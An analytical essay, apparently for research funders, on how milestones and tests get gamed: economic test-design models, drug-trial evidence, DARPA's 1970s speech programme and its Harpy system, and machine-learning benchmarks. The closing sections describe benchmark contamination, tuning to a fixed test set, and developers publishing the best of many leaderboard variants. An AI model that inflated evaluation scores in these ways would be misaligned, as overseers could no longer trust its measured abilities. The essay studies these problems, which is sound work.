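In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) prove that when faking goes undetected, the best test is one that good candidates fake, rather than one that nobody would want to fake. In their model, an agent always wants approval and can secretly misrepresent the facts, at a cost that grows with the size of the lie. One of their examples is a carmaker whose software reduces emissions only during testing.

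Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 100, the funder wants to continue teams at 50 or above, and each point by which a team exaggerates its quality cancels one-twentieth of what the team gains by passing. The funder should set the pass mark at 70. A team at 50 has to exaggerate by 20 points to pass, which is the most that is worthwhile. A team at 49 would need 21 points and would lose more than it gained. Only the teams that the funder wants to continue will therefore pass, but all those below 70 will have to exaggerate to do so.

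Suppose instead that a team loses only one-eightieth of the value of passing for each point it exaggerates. The same calculation would put the pass mark at 130, which is off the scale. If teams are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best the funder can do is set the mark at 100 and pass some honest weak teams at random. A team at 40 would lose 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75, of the value of passing by faking a perfect score, so the funder passes it 25% of the time when it is honest, and faking then gains it nothing. If teams lose even less by exaggerating, the funder also has to fail some good teams. If they lose nothing, the funder learns nothing useful unless it can detect exaggeration.

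Few programme managers would agree to pass weak teams by lottery. A more basic problem is that the funder has to know the true standard and how strongly teams are deterred from faking, and in a preparadigmatic field it probably knows neither. Still, a test is more useful to the funder when the deterrents to faking are stronger. Perez-Richet and Skreta include fines, reputational damage and the discomfort of lying among these deterrents, and hiding part of the test would be another.

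### Gaming before the work starts

Performers can game a milestone most easily while it is being written, because they usually know better than the programme manager what will be difficult. Some funders, including ARIA, also ask applicants to propose their own metrics.

Pearl Meyer's *Setting Annual Incentive Compensation Goals in Biotech*, a pay consultancy's advice to companies, reports that biotech managers typically prefer goals about execution, such as completing a trial, to goals about results, such as the drug working. This preference is defensible because managers control execution but not whether a molecule works, so a bonus for execution is more likely to motivate them and to keep them at the company if the drug fails. For a funder, however, "complete the trial by June" is a poor milestone if any competent team would meet it, because a team would then be almost as likely to pass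 without progress as with it.

In *Goodhart's Law*, Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues describe a similar choice in US defence analysis, where measures of activity are easier to obtain than measures of effect but also easier to manipulate. Their examples include body counts in Vietnam and the readiness rates of fighter aircraft.

A team could also propose work it has already done. It might have an unpublished result, offer to produce it within 18 months, and spend the grant on its next idea. The funder may even be happy with this, since the next idea could be more adventurous than anything the team would have promised. But meeting the milestone is no evidence of what the team did during those 18 months, because it could have met the milestone without doing any new work.

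Once the work is under way, a team may hold back good results to keep its next target low. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and the classic case is the Soviet factory manager who avoided exceeding the plan by much because planners would raise next year's quota. Suppose a programme manager sets each new target 15 points above the last reported score. A team has reached 70 against a target of 60 and expects to reach 80 next year. If it reports 70, its next target will be 85 and it will miss it. If it reports 60, its next target will be 75 and it will pass.

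The team hasn't claimed anything it didn't achieve, but nobody else can use the extra 10 points for a year. The incentive largely disappears when the funder fixes the whole sequence of targets in advance, as DARPA did with several of the limits in its flight-testing programme. But the funder must then guess several years ahead what will be hard.

It is hard to know how often research teams do any of this, because soft targets and delayed results leave little trace. There is much better evidence about what happens when people decide whether to continue their own projects.

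### Evidence from drug development

Drug candidates go through a standard sequence of trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests whether the drug works, and Phase III repeats the test on a much larger group. Later phases therefore check whether earlier decisions to continue were right.

Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies with early-stage ones. The early-stage companies had annual revenues of no more than $30 million and often had only one or two drugs in development. Guedj and Scharfstein divided these companies into those with at least $30 million in cash and those with less.

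| Sponsor | Advanced to Phase II within two years | Of those, advanced to Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Mature firms | 63 of 139 (45%) | 22 of 63 (35%) |
| Early-stage firms with less cash | 28 of 55 (51%) | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| Early-stage firms with more cash | 31 of 41 (76%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |

Tumours shrank in about 6% of patients in early-stage firms' Phase II trials, compared with 12% in mature firms' trials. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers of early-stage firms were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug. They considered whether these firms were taking bigger risks for bigger rewards, but accounting for the drug's novelty and market size did not appreciably change the results. The few drugs that early-stage firms launched also sold less than those of mature firms.

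Inexperience is another possible explanation, though it wouldn't easily account for the gap between early-stage firms with more and less cash. The pattern is suggestive, although it rests on a single success among 31 trials. Early-stage firms short of cash had to persuade outsiders to pay for their next trial, and their record was much closer to that of mature firms. So outside review may help even when the people under review have strong reasons to make themselves look good.

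Mature firms had an advantage because they could stop one drug without stopping everything. In a survey of product innovation, Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, similarly found that firms which drop projects midway tend to run more of them and to reward people for abandoning them efficiently. But size alone doesn't guarantee that a firm will stop weak projects. *Stage-Gate Escalation* describes how such projects survived staged reviews at the phone maker Sony Ericsson. Early on, nobody had the information to refute a business case. Later the information was easier to get, but by then people were concentrating on finishing. When someone revised a case downwards, the extra attention seemed to make cancellation less likely.

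*Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of rewarding a milestone. It uses data on 3,802 drug projects at 42 large companies between 2006 and 2020. Many of these companies had begun to tie managers' bonuses to research goals, often the number of projects that moved to the next phase. The share doing so rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020, and the goals determined about a quarter of variable pay on average.

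Da Rin and colleagues compared drugs that companies had developed in-house with drugs licensed from others, which the researchers expected to face closer scrutiny. In Phase II, where about 30% of drugs advanced on average, licensed drugs were about 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to advance. Most of that gap came from companies with the bonuses, and short-term bonuses accounted for most of the effect. The gap had no clear trend before a company introduced the bonuses and widened afterwards. Companies also accumulated more in-house projects, about one extra after four years and two after nine, compared with a median of six per company.

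They found no such harm in Phase I or Phase III. Their explanation is that project teams know much more than their superiors about whether a drug deserves to enter Phase II, while the evidence for entering the other phases is more standardised. The multitask model would predict roughly this result, because the companies rewarded the number of projects but relied on managers' unmeasured judgement about which ones deserved to advance.

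The companies were not assigned their bonus schemes at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. Licensed drugs are also an imperfect comparison, and *A breath of fresh air* (2009) notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether they do better or worse than in-house ones. But insiders have described the same mechanism. Hal Barron, then head of research at GSK, said "If you reward progression, you will get progression." Da Rin and colleagues quote a review by AstraZeneca, which found that 5 of 28 projects that failed in Phase II for lack of efficacy had entered that phase on weak clinical evidence. The company suggested that volume-based targets had encouraged teams to push projects forward to meet yearly goals.

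The evidence that performers tamper with results is more limited than the evidence that they push weak projects forward. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, examined Phase II and Phase III results in a large public registry. Overall, they found no suspicious cluster of results that had only just reached statistical significance. The exception was Phase III results from small companies, where the number of results jumped at the threshold.

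Adda and colleagues also found more significant results in Phase III than in Phase II, as one would expect if sponsors continue only with promising drugs. This selection explained almost all of the excess for large companies but only part of it for small ones. A small company's future may depend on one trial, as a research team's may depend on one review.

### Reputation, curiosity and repeated dealings

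One could reply that researchers have different motives from executives seeking bonuses. Many took their jobs out of curiosity, they care what colleagues think of them, and they expect to apply to the same funders again.

This is partly true. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and will do some without an incentive, so a fixed wage can work in their model. Perez-Richet and Skreta cite experimental evidence that people dislike the act of lying itself. The large drug companies' clean results are also consistent with organisations being more careful when they have a reputation to protect, although those companies had less at stake in any one trial.

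Yet these restraints work best against outright deception, which most of the behaviour in this section doesn't require. A team that negotiates a comfortable target or spends its last three months on the test can tell its colleagues without much embarrassment. Curiosity doesn't solve the problem either. The performer in the effort example already does as much goal work as it can, and it still spends 80% of its effort on the test when the threshold is 1.8.

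Repeated dealings between a funder and a team can either discourage or encourage working to the test. A programme manager who has worked with a team for ten years is harder to fool, and the team has more to lose from being caught. But the ratchet effect exists only because the two sides will deal with each other again, and a team that expects to apply for another grant also has a reason to keep up an unbroken record of passes. Guedj and Scharfstein found that early-stage firms' drug candidates were about as likely to advance with a large pharmaceutical partner as without one, though they had thought such a partner might restrain a small firm from advancing weak drugs. These partnerships covered 62.5% of the early-stage firms' candidates.

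## The 1971–1976 speech programme, whose target was met and disputed

In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme, Speech Understanding Research, to make computers understand spoken sentences. Researchers had no agreed way to measure success at this. The programme had a partly numerical target, which one system clearly met in 1976. Some of DARPA's own managers still believed the programme had failed, and the agency did not fund the second phase it had planned.

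### How researchers negotiated the target

Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. He went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US computing research. By Roberts's account, the committee's chairman thought making a computer understand human speech was impossible.

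Roberts also consulted a group of specialists. Science Applications Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) records the account of their reaction that Bill Woods of BBN, one of the contractors, gave at a meeting that year. The first list of requirements included noisy input, any number of speakers and a three-year deadline. The specialists said this was impossible, but that they had a good chance of reaching more modest objectives in five years.

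Allen Newell of Carnegie-Mellon University (CMU) led the group. An online history, KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, lists Woods and CMU's Raj Reddy among the group's members, and both later worked on systems that tried to meet the target. So some of the researchers helped set the target for their own work, which gave them a chance to make it easy. DARPA could hardly have avoided this, because few other people knew enough to say what five years of work might achieve.

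*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reproduces the programme's goals. By 1976 a system should understand connected speech (sentences spoken without pauses between words) with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and less than 10% semantic error. It should process the speech in a few times its duration on a computer capable of 100 million instructions per second.

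The remaining conditions had no numbers. The speech would come from "many" cooperative speakers in a quiet room, through a good microphone, with "slight tuning" for each speaker. The system could use a "highly artificial syntax" for a "highly constrained task". The group gave all this "a moderate chance of success".

A semantic error is a mistake that changes what the computer does. If a document-retrieval system recognizes "a" as "the" in a spoken request but still sends the same query to its database, the mistake doesn't count.

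Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow this with another five-year project.

### How Harpy passed

CMU entered two systems. In Hearsay-II, its main effort, separate programs for sounds, words and grammar posted hypotheses on a shared "blackboard" for the others to build on. Bruce Lowerre, a doctoral student, developed the simpler Harpy by working out which design choices had mattered in two earlier CMU systems, Hearsay-I and Dragon. He described this work in his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*.

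Most of Harpy's work took place before anybody spoke to it:

1. The researchers wrote a grammar that defined every sentence the system would accept. Erman and colleagues illustrate this with a toy grammar of seven words and six sentences, such as "please help me" and "please show us everything".
2. A program turned the grammar into a network of words, in which every route from start to finish was a permitted sentence.
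3. The program replaced each word with a smaller network containing its possible pronunciations.
4. It then adjusted the joins between words, because people pronounce a word differently depending on its neighbours.

The finished network for CMU's 1,011-word vocabulary had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. To understand a sentence, Harpy only had to find the route through this network that best matched the sound.

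Harpy used a method called beam search, which processed the sound from left to right, one short segment at a time. At each segment it extended every remaining route, added a score for how well the next node matched the sound, and dropped any route whose total was too far behind the best one. Harpy typically had to check only about 3% of the nodes. Where the sound was unclear, many routes had similar scores and were kept, so one badly pronounced word was less likely to eliminate the correct sentence.

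Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports that Harpy had a 5% semantic error rate on the 1,011-word task. It used 28 million instructions per second of speech, about a tenth of what the target allowed. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), by the programme's steering committee, gives Harpy's sentence accuracy as 91%, so almost half of the sentences it got wrong still led to the right action.

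The sample was large enough that luck is unlikely to explain Harpy's 5% error rate. The test had 184 sentences, spoken by three men and two women, and Harpy got about nine wrong. A system with a true error rate of 10% would get nine or fewer wrong only about 1% of the time.

Hearsay-II's result was much less secure. At the end of 1976 it misunderstood two of 23 new sentences from one speaker, a semantic error rate of 9%, and a third mistake would have put it over the limit. A system that misunderstood one sentence in five on average would do this well about 13% of the time. Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, conclude that Harpy was the only system that clearly met DARPA's specifications.

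### What the target left out

The difficulty of recognising speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary depends on how many of those words could come next at each point. If someone reads aloud from a text that the computer already has, only one word can come next, however many different words the text contains.

Perplexity measures this kind of difficulty. If a sequence of n words has probability P under the grammar, then

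perplexity = P^(−1/n) = 2^H, where H = −(1/n) × log₂ P

H is the average uncertainty per word, in bits. A perplexity of 8 means that H is 3 bits, the same uncertainty as a choice between eight equally likely words.

The speech teams had used a different measure, the branching factor, which is the average number of words that the grammar allows next. Suppose the first word of every four-word sentence in one language can be any of 292 (the largest number of options at any point in Hearsay-II's test) and determines the other three. The branching factor is (292 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4, or about 74. In another language, each of the four words can be any of ten, so the branching factor is 10. The first language looks about seven times harder by this measure, but it has only 292 possible sentences, while the second has 10,000. If all the sentences in each language are equally likely, the perplexities are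 4.1 and 10, which correctly ranks the second language as harder.

Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM, which worked on speech without DARPA funding, introduced perplexity for this purpose. In the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in 1977, Jelinek and colleagues used counterexamples to show that neither vocabulary size nor the branching factor adequately measures difficulty. Jelinek's 2009 retrospective, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, called the branching factor a "false measure". The 1977 publication also compared two IBM tasks with CMU-AIX05, the task on which Harpy met DARPA's target. The last column here gives the three tasks' perplexities converted to bits.

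| Task | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Word perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM-Lasers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 | 4.40 |
| IBM-Raleigh | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 | 2.95 |
| CMU-AIX05 (Harpy) | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 | 2.68 |

Harpy's task had four times the vocabulary of the Raleigh task but a slightly lower perplexity. The Lasers task had almost the same vocabulary as Harpy's but 1.7 more bits of uncertainty per word. Over seven words, the average sentence length in Hearsay-II's test, Harpy's perplexity is equivalent to a choice between about 445,000 equally likely sentences, and that of the Lasers task to a choice between about 1.9 billion.

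(In his 2009 lecture, Jelinek remembered the perplexity of the DARPA task as 2. But he attached that figure to questions about naval ships, while Harpy's task was document retrieval, so the 1977 figure is more reliable.)

CMU's own experiments also showed how much the grammar mattered. Reddy reports that Hearsay-II got about 16% of sentences wrong with the simple grammar Harpy used, and about 42% with a more complex grammar and the same 1,011 words. Semantic error rose less, from 16% to 26%. These results come from about 100 training sentences, so error rates on new sentences may well have been higher.

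Erman and colleagues tested Hearsay-II on 34 sentences, varying the vocabulary and the grammar separately. With the tightest grammar, increasing the vocabulary from 250 to 1,011 words raised the number of sentences with semantic errors from two (5.9%) to four (11.8%). With the vocabulary at 250 words, loosening the grammar raised it from two to seven (20.6%). The numbers are small, but the grammar seems to have mattered more than the vocabulary, even though DARPA had set a numerical requirement for the vocabulary but not for the grammar.

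Perplexity also ignores whether words sound alike. At the 1975 meeting, Reddy showed a table meant to allow for this. Ten spoken digits in random order have a perplexity of 10, but they sound so different that the effective number of choices was only 1.18. For the 26 letters of the alphabet, many of which rhyme, the effective number was 5.39.

In the same table, a chess task with 31 words and another task with 237 words had almost exactly the same equivalent branching factor, a little over 7. This factor was calculated from entropy, so it was in effect a perplexity. People in the programme therefore had a better measure than vocabulary size ten months before the final demonstration, but it was too late to rewrite the target set in 1971.

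### Why the result was disputed

DARPA and the research groups it funded had not worked out all the details of the tests when the programme began. The National Research Council reports that this led to controversy over how the tests were handled, and that some researchers, including DARPA managers, believed the programme had missed its objectives.

The conditions without numbers were open to dispute. Harpy's "many" speakers were five people, each of whom first recorded 20 to 30 sentences so that the researchers could tune the system. This tuning, which could generously be called slight, affected accuracy. On strings of spoken digits, Reddy reports an error rate of 2%, which rose to 7% when Harpy used one set of sound templates for 20 speakers. Over the telephone, the error rate reached 11%.

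The four systems with results were also hard to compare, because each team had mostly chosen its own task:

| System | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Semantic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (CMU) | 1,011 | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II (CMU) | 1,011 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% |
| HWIM (BBN) | 1,097 | 196 | 56% |
| SDC's system | 1,000 | 105 | 76% |

HWIM answered questions about travel planning and let its users say far more at each point than Harpy did. It may have been a worse system or faced a harder problem. Erman and colleagues, who reproduce these figures from a 1979 review, say there was no agreed method for separating system quality from task difficulty. Only Harpy and Hearsay-II ran on the same task with the same test sentences.

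According to KubeDojo, the study group's 1971 report had warned that without good public data nobody would be able to understand different teams' claims. But in November 1975, June Shoup of the Speech Communications Research Laboratory told the DARPA meeting that a common task for the programme's final year was not feasible. By then, each team had built its system around its own subject.

Reddy regards the outcome as a success and one of the few five-year predictions in AI research to come true on time and within budget. He was not a neutral judge, since he had helped to set the target and his laboratory had met it. But J.C.R. Licklider, a former head of DARPA's computing office, agreed that the project had met its main objectives. He thought DARPA had cancelled it anyway because it hadn't produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". DARPA had apparently wanted something that looked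 useful, which meeting the 1971 target didn't guarantee.

Mark Stefik concluded from the programme in 1985 that imposing short-term goals and milestones too early on an underdeveloped field is dangerous. He may be right, but it is hard to be sure that the milestone harmed the speech programme. In November 1975, long before the final test, DARPA's Major Carlstrom told the researchers that money was very tight and that the agency would probably struggle to keep funding speech at the same level. Congress had also restricted the Defense Department in 1969 to research with a direct military use. A better test would have made the result harder to dispute, but it might not have saved the programme.

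### Whether Harpy gamed the target

The target could be gamed because it did not limit how narrow the grammar could be, and a team could reduce its error rate more easily by narrowing the grammar than by getting better at recognising speech.

Harpy's design also depended on a narrow grammar. Its network had to contain every permitted sentence, and Erman and colleagues warn that the network and the computing resources needed to compile it grow very large as the language becomes more complex. Reddy accepted that Harpy would not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words with a richer grammar, although he expected better use of computer storage to solve this.

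Yet CMU passed up several easy ways to improve its score. The target allowed a slightly selected vocabulary, but the researchers did not use this to avoid words that sound alike. They based the grammar on records of how people phrase their requests, and they tested in a computer terminal room rather than a quiet one. They also published branching factors alongside their error rates, which a team trying to hide an easy task would probably not have done.

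The grammar can't explain why Harpy beat Hearsay-II, since both systems used the same one. Erman and colleagues give three likely reasons:

- Harpy was efficient enough to keep more possibilities open.
- It had better rules for the joins between words.
- Its developers had debugged and tuned it much more thoroughly.

The tuning comes closest here to working to the test. Lowerre and Reddy had fixed Harpy's structure early, and it took little computation to run, so they had time to tune it. The Hearsay-II team was still reorganising its system in August 1976, a month before the deadline. Tuning can also make a system look better than it is. In late 1975 Harpy understood 80 to 100% of its training sentences on some programming-language tasks, but only 25 to 48% of test sentences.

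CMU seems to have met a badly specified target honestly. Its success was strong evidence that a computer could understand a small, rigid language from speakers it had been trained on, but much weaker evidence that computers would soon understand people who spoke as they liked, which is closer to what Roberts had originally wanted. Requiring a minimum perplexity would have narrowed this gap, but nobody in the field was using such a measure in 1971.

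### Which methods lasted

After the programme ended, another CMU system, Sphinx, combined Harpy's search method with hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a chain of unseen states with a probability for each move from one state to the next. Programmers also reused Hearsay-II's blackboard outside speech, for example to work out the structure of proteins.

The statistical part of Sphinx goes back to Dragon, which James Baker had built at CMU around a Markov model by 1974. Across a range of tasks, Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but it was 5 to 10 times slower. When Lowerre built Harpy, he kept Dragon's idea of a single network but left out the transition probabilities. Later researchers brought such probabilities back and estimated them from large amounts of recorded speech, as Jelinek's group was already doing at IBM.

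Baker and his wife Janet founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and in 1997 the company released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The National Research Council traces that program directly to the Bakers' work at CMU. A funder who judged methods only by the 1976 results would reasonably have backed Harpy and had little cause to revisit the probabilities Lowerre had removed.

### Common tests after 1984

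DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984, and this time its managers and the funded researchers agreed in advance on how to evaluate the work. It held annual tests with the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, using carefully designed tasks and test materials. The bureau joined CMU, BBN, Dragon Systems and others at the teams' March 1987 meeting in San Diego, where DARPA's programme manager listed performance evaluation and the need for data among the main topics for discussion.

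With the common tests, a team could no longer improve its relative position by choosing an easier language, which had been the main obstacle to comparing systems in 1976. The tests also attracted groups without DARPA contracts, including AT&T and Cambridge University. According to the National Research Council, every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques, which soon reached commercial products.

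*Performance vs. Perplexity*, a summary of results on later tasks, shows some of the progress. One of these tasks, Resource Management, consisted of questions about naval ships. It had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, like Harpy's task, but a perplexity of 60, or 5.9 bits per word, compared with 2.7 bits for Harpy's. Later systems got about 4% of the words wrong, close to Harpy's 3%, despite more than twice the uncertainty per word. The tests probably don't account for all of this improvement, because computers also became much faster in the meantime.

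The same summary confirms that perplexity only partly solved the problem of measuring difficulty. Spoken digits and a set of air-travel queries had similar perplexities, 11 and 12, but error rates of about 0% and 4%. Conversational speech had a lower perplexity than broadcast news, yet systems got 30% of its words wrong, compared with 20% for the news. The common tests could still compare systems without a perfect measure of difficulty because everyone worked on the same recordings.

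The National Research Council also reports that the tests may have narrowed the range of approaches researchers tried. This is plausible, because a new method often starts out worse than an established one that many teams have refined. A new method that is five points behind at the first annual test and three behind at the second may be the more promising of the two, but copying the leader will look safer. Critics also saw the tests as a sign that DARPA had become less interested in basic research.

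Researchers in the wider field of computational linguistics converged on statistical methods. KubeDojo reports that only one of 39 papers at the field's main conference used them in 1990, compared with 48 of 62 in 2003. Researchers may have abandoned good alternatives, or statistical methods may have worked better and the tests made this obvious. The history of speech recognition gives some support to both views. The tests helped statistical methods spread, but Baker had developed his version in the 1970s, when it was far outside the mainstream at CMU and there was no annual ranking to discourage him.

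## How machine-learning benchmark scores rise without the ability they stand for

Shared tests like DARPA's speech evaluations have since spread throughout machine learning, where researchers call them benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, for example 500 programming problems and the percentage that a model solves. Benchmarks are attractive as ready-made milestones because anyone can run them, but scores can rise without any improvement in the ability the designers meant to measure. How often this happens seems to vary a lot between benchmarks.

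Many benchmarks are weak measures even before anyone tries to raise a score. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined the ability being measured, but the reviewers considered 48% of those definitions contested. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers independently assessed just 46 of the articles and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

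Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. On these benchmarks, a team could halve its model's failure rate by fixing trivial failures and leaving the dangerous ones.

### Test items in the training data

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and that text may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen without any intention to cheat.

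SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard test of programming ability, was especially exposed because its problems and their original fixes were all public. The problems come from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and passes if its own fix satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after engineers had checked 1,699 problems from an earlier version and kept 500.

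OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 for two reasons. One was contamination, which OpenAI first noticed in its own models, according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

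OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about every problem. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to draw out details from each model, while a judge model rated how much each one revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced original fixes or exact wording for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

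This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but doesn't say how much more likely.

The second reason was that the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most of the faulty tests either required one particular way of writing the fix or checked for features missing from the problem description.

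That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without cheating or luck would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. A programme manager who raised a milestone from 80% to 85% to make it more demanding would then have set a target that could be met only through contamination or very lucky guesses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page.

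Contamination doesn't always account for much of a score. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on roughly 1,200 new problems written to match GSM8K, a popular school mathematics benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but many of the strongest did about equally well on both sets. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, even though contamination has probably raised its scores over time.

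### Repeated tuning against one test set

A team that keeps every change that raises its test score gradually fits its method to the chance features of that particular test, even if it never sees the questions. This problem is called adaptive overfitting.

Suppose a team tries 20 changes to a model, none of which improves its general ability. Each change affects the results on 40 borderline questions out of 1,000, and each of those results is as likely to improve as to get worse. If the team keeps only the changes that raise the total score, it gains an average of 2.5 questions per attempt. After 20 attempts, the model's score is on average 5 percentage points higher on these questions, but no higher on a new set.

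By 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same few test sets for years, which might be expected to raise scores much more than the ability to classify new images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

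However, the models' ranking stayed largely the same, and gains on the old tests corresponded to slightly larger gains on the new ones. This is hard to reconcile with adaptive overfitting, which should have made newer models' scores fall furthest because they had benefited from more years of tuning.

Most of the ImageNet drop seems to have come from the new photographs. Recht and colleagues selected them partly by estimating, from a small number of judgements, the share of people who agreed that a photograph matched its label. Some photographs were selected by chance and were harder than the estimates suggested, which is an example of regressional Goodhart in the test itself. Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, corrected for this and accounted for all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop.

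Later replications mostly agree:

- Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed 50,000 lost test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that the ranking of classifiers remained broadly reliable.
- Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one set of data before a final ranking on another. They found little substantial overfitting.
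- Miller and colleagues (2020) wrote new questions for SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, and found no sign of adaptive overfitting. Yet the same models lost 14 points on average on questions about Reddit posts and 17 on questions about Amazon reviews.

So adaptive overfitting has done less damage than many people feared, at least to rankings. The evidence is less reassuring about contamination, because these systems mostly learned from fixed training sets that the benchmarks' designers had separated from the test questions. It is also less reassuring for a funder who sets a fixed threshold. A classifier that scored 80% on the original ImageNet test would typically have scored 66 to 69% on the new one. It would have kept the same rank but passed a 75% milestone only on the original test.

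### Submitting many variants and publishing the best

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts these votes into a rating for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many private variants and published only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

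To see what this can do, suppose that all 27 variants are equally good, and that each one's score is its true level plus an independent, normally distributed error. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high, where a standard error is the typical size of the error. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

1 − 0.9772²⁷ ≈ 46%

On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard errors above the true level.

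Passing a milestone is much weaker evidence of progress when a team can submit many times and count its best score. Suppose the threshold is two standard errors above the current best method, and real progress would mean reaching that level. A team with one submission passes 50% of the time with progress and 2.3% of the time without, a likelihood ratio of 22. A team that submits the best of 27 passes almost always with progress and 46% of the time without, so the ratio falls to 2.2. If the funder was 30% confident of progress beforehand, a pass raises its confidence to 90% in the first case but only to 48% in the second.

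Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objected to much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the paper's headline gain of about 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. The criticism is fair, and the paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as visitors cast new votes. It also says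 that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for.

LMArena's reply about the identical copies is less convincing. LMArena argues that the copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between their scores is just noise. That is probably right, but choosing the best of many scores inflates the result because the scores are noisy. The copies' intervals of roughly 20 points either way suggest a standard error of about 11, if they are 95% intervals, so the best of 27 scores would be about 21 points too high. LMArena's own figure is 11 points for the best of 50, which is expected to be about 2.25 standard errors too high. That implies a standard error of about 5 and an inflation of about 10 points for 27 variants, so the two sides disagree by a factor of about two.

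Fresh votes eventually correct an inflated rating, but a go/no-go review has a fixed date, and the team will choose its best score just before it. The developer Willison complained that the operators' first response had not addressed the cherry-picking. LMArena later announced that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the winning variant's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

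LMArena also argues that testing variants helps developers find their best model, which is true when the variants really differ. If their true scores vary as much as the measurement errors do, half of the winner's measured lead over the average variant is real.

All variants answer the same questions on a fixed benchmark, so their errors tend to be similar and picking the highest score inflates the result less. If the errors have correlation r, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured r across five variants of a small model and found 0.90 when they pooled all the questions. That would reduce the inflation for 27 variants from 2.0 standard errors to 0.6. But the score was an average of two tests, and the shorter one, with under 9% of the questions, contributed 91% of the score's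 variance. The correlation between the actual scores was 0.46, so the inflation would be about 1.5 standard errors.

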